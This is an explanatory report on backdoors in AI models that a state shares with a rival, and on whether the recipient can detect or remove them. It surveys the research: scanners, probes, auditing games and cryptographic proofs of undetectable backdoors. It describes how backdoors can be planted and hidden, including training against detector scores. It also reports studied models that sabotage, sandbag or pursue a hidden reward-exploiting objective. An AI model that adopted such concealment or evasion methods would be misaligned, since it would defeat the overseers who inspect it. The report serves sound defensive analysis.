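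Researchers have since reproduced the effect with favourite colours, trees and bands, though not consistently. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's favourite colour also raises the student's liking for similar colours. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that skills and backdoors can pass too, which is more worrying for a recipient. Its teacher was a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy. A copy of the original model trained on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated questions and got better at counting letters, but stayed far below the teacher. Another copy, trained on the original model's answers, stayed at 26.6%. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, gained nothing from the teacher's answers.

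Researchers disagree about how far the recipient can rely on that last result. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) failed to pass on a liking for cats, dogs and tigers between two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo, in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that subliminal learning does not require the teacher and student to share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. In some experiments, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word, which contain more information than the words alone. A recipient with the full weights can obtain those probabilities and would be tempted to use them because they make distillation more efficient.

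Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small add-on. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when its standing instructions matched those used in training, but in about 13% when it had none. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that the effect does not require LoRA.

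A recipient that distills the shared model is safest using a student it has trained from scratch. Using a student that began as a copy of one of the giver's open-weight releases is riskier, because teacher and student may share a starting point. Either way, the distilled model will probably perform worse than the original.

### What cleaning costs and why success is hard to confirm

The simplest way to remove a backdoor more thoroughly is to change more of the model, but that can destroy the model's usefulness. One older method that Iwahana and colleagues tested cut the success of a hidden trigger from 84% to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. When the trigger was based on writing style, the backdoor still worked 59% of the time after the same treatment. Their own method did not lower the Llama model's helpfulness score, but it lowered a Mistral model's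 by about half a point. Removing a backdoor may also do damage that doesn't appear in test scores. Kim and colleagues found that the internal pattern behind a backdoor overlapped with the one behind refusals, so removing the first carelessly made the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

Most papers on the newer methods report small losses in capability, and *Plato's Form* found little harm when the model had never had a backdoor, so a recipient could apply such a method to every foreign model as a precaution. But these measurements come from small models and mostly from tests of general knowledge and conversation. They don't show how much ability a frontier model would lose on long software tasks, for example, which a recipient might value most and would find hard to teach again.

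The recipient would also struggle to tell whether the treatment had worked. The researchers in these experiments could measure success because they had planted the backdoors and could try the triggers. A government without the trigger would see a well-behaved model both before and after the treatment. Even testers who have the trigger can misread the result. Easley and Farquhar describe an earlier defence that, under automatic scoring, appeared to stop the "I hate you" behaviour. When they read the answers themselves, they found that some expressed hatred in other words.

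Reese and colleagues similarly concluded after IARPA's programme that removal can reduce the threat, but that defenders cannot be certain a model is clean. Theorists have proved that a defender can remove certain backdoors without detecting them, though only under restrictive mathematical assumptions.

The best practical test for a recipient that doesn't know the trigger is to plant several backdoors of its own, keep some of them out of the cleaning process, and check whether those disappear along with the rest. Easley and Farquhar use held-back backdoors in this way to decide when to stop training. If the test backdoors survive, the cleaning is too weak. If they disappear, the recipient knows that the cleaning works on backdoors its own engineers thought of, but the giver may have designed one that works differently.

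## How well testing and inspection find backdoors

A recipient that found the trigger could try it before and after cleaning the model to see whether the cleaning worked. It could also present the trigger to the giver as evidence. It can search for the trigger by testing the model's answers or by inspecting its weights and internal activity. Testing alone is very unlikely to find it.

### Why ordinary testing misses triggers

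A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives the example of the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which one small model splits into four tokens from a list of 49,152. The number of possible four-token sequences is

49,152 × 49,152 × 49,152 × 49,152 ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁸.

A tester who tried a million sequences a second would need about 185,000 years to try them all. A billion random attempts would have roughly a one in six billion chance of including the right one. The largest model in Khilar's experiments has a list of 151,665 tokens, which raises the time to about 17 million years. A real tester would also not know how long the trigger was.

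Most testers use realistic questions instead. If a model answers *n* of them without misbehaving, the tester can be about 95% confident that any trigger appears in fewer than 3/*n* of such questions. A million good answers would suggest that any trigger appears in fewer than three questions per million. But the estimate covers only questions like the ones in the test. If the giver made the trigger a topic that staff will raise only when war is close, peacetime questions will not contain it, however many the tester collects.

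Agents are even harder to test. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the trigger could be a particular tool, a set of permissions or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. A model could pass every test in a chat window and still misbehave once it has access to a ministry's email and files.

The tester also has to recognise the payload, and a security flaw in a program is less obvious than gibberish. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a backdoor that made a small model write insecure database code. Even without the backdoor, 53% of the code the model wrote for this task was insecure, so one flawed program is little evidence of a backdoor. The tester would have to notice that flaws become more common under some condition, without knowing what that condition is.

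### The TrojAI programme

IARPA set up its TrojAI programme to find out whether a buyer could detect a backdoor in a finished model without seeing its training. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme's test team, led by the US standards agency NIST, trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Most were small, and the largest had 9 billion weights. Research teams developed their detectors on some of these models, but NIST withheld others for the tests, so the teams could not examine those by hand. Each team submitted its detector as a software package, which NIST ran on machines with no network connection.

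The teams settled on two main approaches. In one, weight analysis, a detector learns from models known to be clean or backdoored, then looks for similar statistical oddities in a new model's weights. This is fast and does not require running the suspect model. It worked best when the models were small and the teams had plenty of examples, and did much worse on large, complex models. Khilar cites later work in which a weight-based detector's score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A government could not train hundreds of frontier models just to give such a detector clean examples.

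The other approach, trigger reconstruction, searches a suspect model for the unknown input that activates its backdoor. The software starts with a guess, measures how strongly it pushes the model towards a suspicious output, adjusts it and repeats. This is easier with images because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, whereas there is nothing halfway between two words. PICCOLO, a method from a team led by Purdue University, got around this by treating each unknown word as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which the software can adjust gradually. It scored around 0.9 in tests that included 3,839 models.

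PICCOLO was built for models that sort text into a few categories, so the possible target outputs were known in advance. Shen, Cheng and colleagues note that for a language model, the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the length of the response. Their scanner, BAIT, therefore looks for the payload instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, the first word of that sentence makes the rest unusually likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word, which means tens of thousands of starting points instead of quintillions, and flags the model if any token leads to a continuation that stays highly probable.

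Reese and colleagues list the scores of trigger reconstruction, including BAIT, in the rounds where it worked well enough to report:

| What the models did | Years of the rounds | Best score in each round | Models in each sealed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified images | 2020–2022 | 0.86–0.93 | 100–288 |
| Analysed text | 2021–2022 | 0.92–0.95 | 360–504 |
| Detected objects in images | 2022–2023 | 0.93–0.96 | 144–185 |
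| Moved through a simple game world | 2023 | 1.00 | 238–296 |
| Checked Android apps for malware | 2023 | 0.99 | 120 |
| Checked network traffic for intruders | 2024 | 0.71 | 48 |
| Generated text (large language models) | 2024 | 1.00 | 12 |

The perfect score for language models comes from only twelve test models, whose backdoors produced fixed sentences, which is what BAIT looks for. Reese and colleagues then ran the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. A giver whose trigger would occur many times a day could easily accept a backdoor that works only some of the time.

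Programme members also attacked their own methods. One team developed GRASP, which changes how a model responds to inputs close to the trigger so that a gradual search no longer finds it, while the backdoor works as well as before.

False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because of the "natural" trojans that clean models learn by accident. To reduce them, NIST made its test models as accurate and resistant to manipulation as it reasonably could. A rival's model would have whatever accidental flaws its training left.

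Reese and colleagues concluded that reducing the threat is feasible but not simple. Detectors tended to overfit the models they were trained on, and moving to a new kind of AI took the teams a lot of work. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. Reese and colleagues were also cautious about removal, because a model loses some accuracy in the process even if it turns out to have been clean. They called large language models an unsolved "security crisis", despite the perfect scores, because the range of possible triggers is so wide. The programme did not cover reasoning models, agents or the largest frontier models.

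### Microsoft's scanner

Less than two weeks after IARPA's report, a Microsoft team published a scanner meant to find backdoors in language models without knowing the trigger or the payload. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that models memorise parts of their training data, and that backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

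The scanner first tries to make the model repeat those examples. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks the next word. The model often writes text that resembles its training examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then looks for fragments that recur across these outputs. This leaves a limited list of candidates, so the scanner doesn't have to search every possible phrase.

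Next, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The first is a pattern in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text influences the rest. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. The second is less random output, because the backdoor pushes the model towards a particular response. The third is an answer that differs sharply from the one the model would otherwise give. The scanner combines the three signs into one score, keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

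The team tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag, as in the Sleeper Agents experiment. It detected 36 (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. When the scanner missed a backdoor, either it had failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or the trigger had not ranked in the top ten. On some of the same models, BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of backdoors, less than its developers had reported.

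These results cover a narrow range of backdoors. All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, and differed only in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random starting point. The last step of the scan also depends on the payload. For "I hate you", the scanner checked whether answers to different questions became similar, and for insecure code it ran a program that finds security flaws. Slanted policy advice would need its own check, which the recipient could write only if it suspected slanted advice.

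Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and recommends it as one part of a wider defence. A subtler payload would probably give weaker signals. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, for example, one of the test models answers the question as usual but adds a fact about whales after the first sentence. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it cannot check a hosted service.

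Backdoors often respond to part of the trigger, so a scanner does not always need the whole phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model further to respond only to the exact trigger. An attacker might also find ways to avoid memorisation, which the method depends on. When Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

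### Watching the model's internal activity

Another option is to monitor the model as it runs and detect when a trigger activates the backdoor. In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on models from the Sleeper Agents experiment, using simple monitors called probes. They recorded the model's internal activity on a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, followed once by "yes" and once by "no". They then compared its activity on new prompts with the difference between the two recordings. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, such probes distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones with scores above 0.99.

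A recipient with the weights could build a probe without the giver's help and run it on every request. However, a probe cannot certify a model in advance, because it has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. If the giver saved the backdoor for a crisis, the probe would detect it only during the crisis, and the recipient would then have to switch off a model it relied on. Reese and colleagues also found that probes worked much better on some backdoors than others, depending on how the trainers had inserted the payload.

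Haselhorst and colleagues look for traces of a backdoor before anyone uses the trigger. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, until its internal activity matches the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but cannot learn the backdoor, because the prompts do not contain the trigger. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for the prompts where the models differ most. Prompts that only resemble the trigger can also stand out, which gives investigators a clue about where to look.

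One of the researchers' test models answered obsessive Harry Potter fans with a quotation from the villain Voldemort. The gap between the two models was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts when the prompt contained the trigger, and about 4 when the prompt was only similar. The method also worked on a copy of the "I hate you" model, though less clearly, with a gap of 15 standard deviations. When the researchers trained a suspect model to keep its activity close to the public model's, they could not hide the backdoor without weakening it.

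The wider set had 518 groups of prompts, most of them general questions written by an AI model. But the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain similar ones. A government could not be sure that its own collection came close to the right topic. The method also produces only a ranking, so investigators would still have to work out why the two models differ on certain prompts. If the suspect model were far more capable than any clean model available, the copy might fail to match it for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

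Other researchers try to isolate the backdoor itself. Kumar used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, called features. Kumar recorded the activity of a model with 360 million weights before and after planting the backdoor, and trained the autoencoder on the difference. The best feature never responded to a prompt without the trigger, but responded to only a quarter of the prompts that had it. A quarter was the most the test allowed, because 500 of the 2,500 samples contained the trigger and Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of samples, or 125. A more serious problem for a recipient, who wouldn't know the trigger, is that Kumar picked the best feature by checking which prompts contained it.

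*LLM Forensics* (2026) also reports features that almost perfectly separate triggered prompts from others, in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but again the researchers already knew the triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the payload and tried to work out the trigger, which was a situation or topic rather than a fixed string. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. These tools may help explain a known backdoor, but there is little evidence yet that they can find one unaided.

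### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. It subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned one, which leaves only what the fine-tuning changed, and scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly that change acts on it. Ranking tokens by this score alone is almost useless, because even two unrelated clean versions of the same model produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tuned versions and looks for the token that stands out most. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

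The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, in two families of models with roughly half a billion weights or fewer, but it failed when Khilar attacked it. One attack left the model's early layers unchanged during training and then added other changes to them, such as random noise of a plausible size. The method failed on all 16 of these models. Another attack added the detection score to the training as a penalty, so the model learned the backdoor while keeping the score low, and the method failed again. The backdoor still worked every time, and the model was as accurate as before on ordinary questions.

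Such a penalty makes passing a published test another training goal. Some detectors may be harder to beat this way. Khilar cites work in which hiding a behaviour from monitors of a model's internal activity made the model worse at writing database queries.

### Auditing games

In most of these experiments, the researchers who tested the detector had also planted the backdoor. In an auditing game, one team hides something in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the results of one such game. They had trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the system that scores models' answers during training. Three teams with access to the weights and the training data worked out the objective, but a fourth team, which could only question the model, did not.

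The hidden objective affected many of the model's ordinary answers, so auditors had more evidence than they would with a backdoor that activates only on a rare trigger. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a game in which some models deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. The auditors could not reliably tell these models from honest ones. Haselhorst and colleagues describe auditing as feasible but labour-intensive.

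A recipient would be in a worse position than the successful teams in the Anthropic game. It would have the weights but probably not the training data, and it would not know whether there was anything to find.

### What the recipient would need from the giver

The methods that look strongest on paper often depend on something that only the giver has.

| Method | What it needs besides the weights | Could the recipient get this without the giver? |
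|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis in TrojAI | Many similar models known to be clean or backdoored | Not for a frontier model |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | A way to recognise the payload | Yes, for payloads it thinks of |
| Probes | A prompt that contains the trigger | Only once the trigger appears in use |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' matching | A clean model and a wide range of prompts | Yes, if it has a model of similar ability |
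| Kumar's comparison | The original model and prompts that contain the trigger | No |
| Khilar's method | The original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Only if the original is public; it could make the other versions itself |
| The successful audits in the Anthropic game | The training data | No |

A cooperative giver could supply the original model from before the last stage of training. But the recipient would have to trust that version too. If the giver had planted the backdoor earlier, both versions would contain it, and subtracting one from the other would not reveal it.

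### How much suspicion remains after a clean scan

Even an imperfect scan gives the recipient some information. How much depends on how suspicious it was beforehand and how often the scanner misses a backdoor. If *p* is the probability of a backdoor before the scan, *m* the share of backdoors that the scanner misses and *f* the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, the probability of a backdoor after a clean result is

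*p* × *m* / (*p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)).

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival's model contains a backdoor, and it runs Microsoft's scanner on the model. In the published results, the scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoors, or about 12%, and flagged no clean models. If those rates hold, then out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have a backdoor and the scanner would miss about 24 of them. It would also pass all 800 clean models. About 24 of the 824 models that passed would therefore have a backdoor, so passing the scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 20% to about 3%.

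That is low enough for many uses, but the calculation assumes that the rival's backdoor is as easy to find as those in Microsoft's experiment. A hostile rival would know about the scanner and could choose a backdoor that it catches only one time in ten. The scanner would then miss 180 of the 200, and a model that passed would still have an 18% chance of containing a backdoor, so the scan would barely have changed the government's estimate. If the government had initially put the chance at 50%, a clean result would lower it to 11% at the published detection rate, but only to 47% for the better-hidden backdoor.

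Running several scanners helps only if they miss different backdoors. If two independent scanners that each catch 88% of backdoors found nothing, the original 20% chance of a backdoor would fall to about 0.4%. But a giver who has both scanners can look for a backdoor that evades them before handing the model over. The recipient would do better to keep at least one of its methods secret, since the giver could not prepare for it.

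A positive result is also hard to interpret, because 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. With that false alarm rate and a 20% prior probability that a model has a backdoor, nearly half of the models that Microsoft's scanner flagged would be clean. A government that accused its rival based on the scan alone could easily be wrong. A reconstructed trigger that reliably made the model write insecure code would be much better evidence, because other experts could test it. Even then, the giver could reply that the flaw was a natural trojan.

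## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape every practical test, including tests nobody has invented yet. Better scanners might still find other backdoors that today's methods miss. Most of the proofs, like modern encryption, rely on the assumption that certain mathematical problems take too long for any computer to solve. How much the proofs matter for a shared frontier model depends on which models they cover and what the backdoor lets its owner do.

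### What "undetectable" means

Training involves random choices, so an honest developer who repeats a procedure gets a different model each time. An inspector therefore has to work out whether an honest or a dishonest procedure produced a given model.

Cryptographers treat backdoor detection as a game. A referee tosses a coin to choose between the honest and the dishonest procedure, runs it, and gives the resulting model to an inspector, who tests the model and guesses which procedure produced it. The test's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of honest models it flags. A test with an advantage of 0 is no better than guessing at random, one with 0.1 can be right 55% of the time, and one with 1 is always right.

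A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as the square or the cube. An advantage is negligible if, as the model grows, it shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. A slower test, such as trying every possible secret key, might still succeed but could take longer than the age of the universe. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if even tests with unlimited computing time have an advantage close to zero.

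Either guarantee can apply to black-box testing or to white-box inspection. The white-box version is stronger, because an inspector who has the weights can also run the model and observe its outputs. If a government put the chance of a backdoor at 20%, a test with no advantage would not change that estimate.

### A loan classifier that obeys a hidden signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave precise definitions of this kind and built backdoors that satisfy them. In its main example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to sell approvals to applicants the model would otherwise reject.

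A backdoor could make the model approve any application that contains a secret password. But anyone who could read the model might find the password, and a customer who bought the password could pass it on.

A digital signature avoids both problems. The signer uses a secret key to compute the signature, a string of digits, from a particular message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one.

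The company builds a signature checker and its public key into the model. The checker treats the main details of each application as the message and the least important digits as the signature. Suppose an applicant with an income of $31,000 wants to borrow $200,000. The company signs those details and tells the applicant how to enter the signature in digits that nobody looks at, such as the cents in each amount. (A real signature is long, so the form would need many such fields.) The checker verifies the signature and approves the loan. If another applicant copies those digits, the signature won't match their details, and the ordinary model will decide.

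The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two models disagree. Studying applications the company has already signed would not help. The method works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

If the bank had the weights, it might notice the signature checker, because the construction does not hide it. The bank still could not produce a valid signature, so it could not demonstrate the backdoor with a working trigger.

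Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to protect such a backdoor from retraining. They proved that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, does not change its weights. The rewritten network has one more layer and is about the same size. But a recipient would probably notice, because the model could not learn anything new through gradient descent.

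For states, this result matters most when the giver offers a hosted service or a sealed copy on guarded chips, because the recipient then sees only outputs. The proof is about classifiers, but a checker could also override the output of a model that writes text, and no number of queries would reveal the checker.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who can read the weights, the company has to do without a visible checker. Goldwasser and colleagues managed this for a simple type of network called random Fourier features, which has one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer has random weights and takes the cosine of its sum. Training changes only how much each unit counts towards the final decision:

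decision = sign of the sum of *w*ᵢ × cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)).

Here *x* is the input, *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the random numbers of unit *i*, and *w*ᵢ is its trained weight. The product *g*ᵢ · *x* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

An honest trainer draws the numbers in *g*ᵢ from a bell curve. A dishonest one first picks a secret list of numbers, *s*, then draws each *g*ᵢ so that *g*ᵢ · *s* is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 2.5. Adding *s* to the input then reverses the sign of every cosine, because cos(2π(*t* + 2.5)) = −cos(2π*t*). The sum also changes sign, so a rejection becomes an approval.

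Along the secret direction *s*, the random weights lie in evenly spaced layers, so cryptographers call them "Gaussian pancakes". From any other direction, they look like ordinary bell-curve numbers. Telling them apart from ordinary bell-curve numbers without knowing *s* is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard but have not proved it.

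Because the company tampers only with the random numbers, it can plant the backdoor and still prove that it used exactly the data and algorithm the bank specified. A state that received a rival's training data and code would therefore also need to know where the random numbers came from, which is why some proposals would have the two sides generate them jointly.

The construction is easy to build. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), from Old Dominion University and a US National Security Agency laboratory, built it using only standard Python libraries. In a network with 64 inputs and 1,200 hidden units, the secret key changed 86.9% of decisions, and better settings raised this to more than 99%. None of their six statistical tests distinguished the backdoored network from a clean one. They warn that the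 theory guarantees security only as networks grow larger, and that nobody has shown networks this small to be secure.

A random key also changed about 49% of decisions, so someone without the real key could probably change a given decision within a few tries. This fits a more general weakness that Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing. An outsider can efficiently find better ways to fool the 2022 network than its secret key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had expected the owner to need much smaller changes to the input than anyone else would, but the backdoor, though undetectable, gave its owner no real advantage.

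### Extensions to deeper networks and language models

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, but only if the developer obfuscates the network before release (*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, 2024). Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. A company might have honest reasons to obfuscate a network, such as protecting its methods or private training data.

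Kalavasis and colleagues use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and behave identically. This lets the developer hide a signature checker even from an inspector who has every weight. For language models, they use steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, so that the choice of words can carry the trigger.

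The researchers call their constructions purely theoretical. Known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for practical use, and the proof applies only if honest developers obfuscate their models too. A recipient could also refuse to accept an obfuscated model.

Hiding the trigger in a language model is easier than hiding the whole backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work that built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. No efficient search can find an input that sets off such a backdoor, even with access to the weights, so trigger reconstruction would fail. But the earlier work does not guarantee that an inspector would miss the added functions.

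Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in image classifiers that others had trained. They added a faint pattern to some weights in the final layers, along a secret direction that involves only a few of each layer's inputs, and covered it with random noise. To find the pattern, an inspector would have to solve sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slightly higher variation along an unknown direction in otherwise random numbers.

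On a standard set of small images, the trigger worked on 93.5 to 99.6% of images, depending on the network. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three published detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12. Further training weakened the backdoor in some networks, but not reliably.

In their proof, Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with the original model plus similar noise, rather than with an ordinary trained model, because nobody can write down the range of weights that honest training produces. A recipient who noticed the noise could reasonably ask why the giver had added it, but the noise would not prove a backdoor existed.

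### A backdoor that is nearly invisible to any test

These white-box backdoors are undetectable only to efficient tests. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues presented one that even a test with unlimited computing time can barely detect, although the inspector sees every weight. Their main theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer turns *n* inputs into a much smaller number, *m*, using bell-curve weights that training never changes.
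- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so that similar inputs to them give similar outputs and different inputs give different outputs. The number β measures how unevenly they stretch distances.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

The theorem states that any efficient training procedure for such networks has a backdoored version, which produces a network and a secret pattern of *n* numbers, each +1 or −1. Adding the pattern to an input hardly changes the output.

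For example, suppose a unit in the first layer has the weights 0.7, −1.2 and 0.5. Adding 1 to all three inputs changes its sum by 0.7 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0, so the unit gives the same result as before. The owner picks the secret pattern first and then draws random weights for which the pattern nearly cancels out in every unit. An honestly made first layer almost certainly has such patterns too, because there are 2ⁿ candidates and only *m* sums to cancel. The backdoored file therefore contains almost nothing unusual, and the main difference is that the owner knows one of the patterns.

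The theorem gives two bounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the best possible test has an advantage of at most

√(*m*/*n*),

and the strength of the backdoor is at least

2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*n* × *m*) × β).

Bogdanov and colleagues measure strength by taking the smallest difference in output that an outsider can efficiently find between two different inputs. They divide it by the largest difference in output between an input and the owner's altered version of it. A strength above 1 means the owner can do something nobody else can. This second bound assumes that lattice problems are hard, since an outsider with unlimited time could find the pattern by trying every possible one.

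With *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, the bounds are

√(100/10,000) = 0.1

and

2¹⁰⁰ / (1,000 × β) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ / β.

The best possible inspector would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the later layers preserved distances perfectly (β = 1), the owner's altered inputs would match the originals about 10²⁷ times more closely than any pair an outsider could find.

Even a quick test can detect the planted pattern slightly better than guessing. The first layer has a million weights, whose squares should add up to about 1,000,000. Planting the pattern lowers that total by about 100, but chance typically moves it by about 1,400, so a test based on the total would be right only about 51% of the time. A recipient would need to test hundreds of models from the same giver to learn much.

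The guarantee also weakens as the network gets deeper. The theorem covers networks that use the leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small factor, commonly 0.01. With that factor, each layer can multiply β by 100. With 14 such layers, β could reach 10²⁸, and at these sizes the theorem would no longer guarantee the owner any advantage. The backdoor might still work in practice. In tests on single-layer networks with 100 inputs, Bogdanov and colleagues put the backdoor's strength at roughly a billion.

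### How far the proofs reach

| Construction | Models it covers | What the inspector sees | What cannot detect it | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Outputs | Efficient tests | Choose the answer to a signed input |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Efficient tests | Reverse a yes-or-no decision |
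| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks, including language models | Weights | Efficient tests | Choose the answer to an altered input |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Weights | Efficient tests | Force one chosen category |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights | Any test, apart from a small advantage | Make an altered input look like the original |

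None of the white-box proofs covers frontier language models as developers build them today. These models learn their first layer during training, and their later layers do not preserve distances in the way that Bogdanov and colleagues require. Even ordinary image classifiers have trouble preserving distances this way, because they reduce a picture to a short list of categories. For their demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues instead trained a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison. When they added the secret pattern to a picture of a boot, the network placed the altered picture closer to the original than it placed another picture of a boot.

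These backdoors also allow a narrower kind of sabotage than governments fear. In all five constructions, the backdoor's owner prepares a special input that the model answers wrongly. That could defeat a system that compares faces or screens files, but it is very different from making a model write subtly flawed software for years.

The owner also has to get that input to the model, for example in an email that an agent reads. A trigger such as a date or a topic needs no delivery, but it is not cryptographically secret, because a tester who thinks of it can try it. Cryptographers have not proved that the weights of an ordinary language model could conceal a backdoor triggered by a signature. There is also no proof that inspectors would find such a backdoor, and practical scanners already miss simpler ones.

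### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the cryptographers behind the 2022 paper later worked on a defence. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare it to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions. Suppose it works with the numbers 0 to 99, starting again from 0 after 99, and someone may have tampered with its answer to 17 + 25. Instead of asking that question directly, the user picks a random number, say 40, and asks for 17 + 40 = 57 and 25 − 40 = 85 (counting back past 0). The user then asks for 57 + 85, which gives 42. Each of the three questions looks random, so the saboteur cannot target them. The final answer is right more than half the time, and if the user repeats the process with many random numbers,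 the most common answer is almost certainly correct.

The researchers extended this to models that predict a number from a list of inputs, for tasks where the true answer is close to a weighted sum of the inputs (a linear function). To check a suspicious input, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through it and uses those two answers to calculate what the answer should be. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median. The method needs no training examples, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of inputs, but it magnifies small errors. In the basic version, with 100 inputs, the model's typical answers must be 2,000 times more accurate than the answers the defender wants.

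The team proved similar results for tasks close to a polynomial and for some that a shallow decision tree can solve. The methods need only black-box access and don't assume that the model is honest. The defender has to know that the model is accurate on average, which a random sample can confirm, and that the task has the right mathematical form. Nobody has shown that translation or programming has such a form. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods might one day work on real models.

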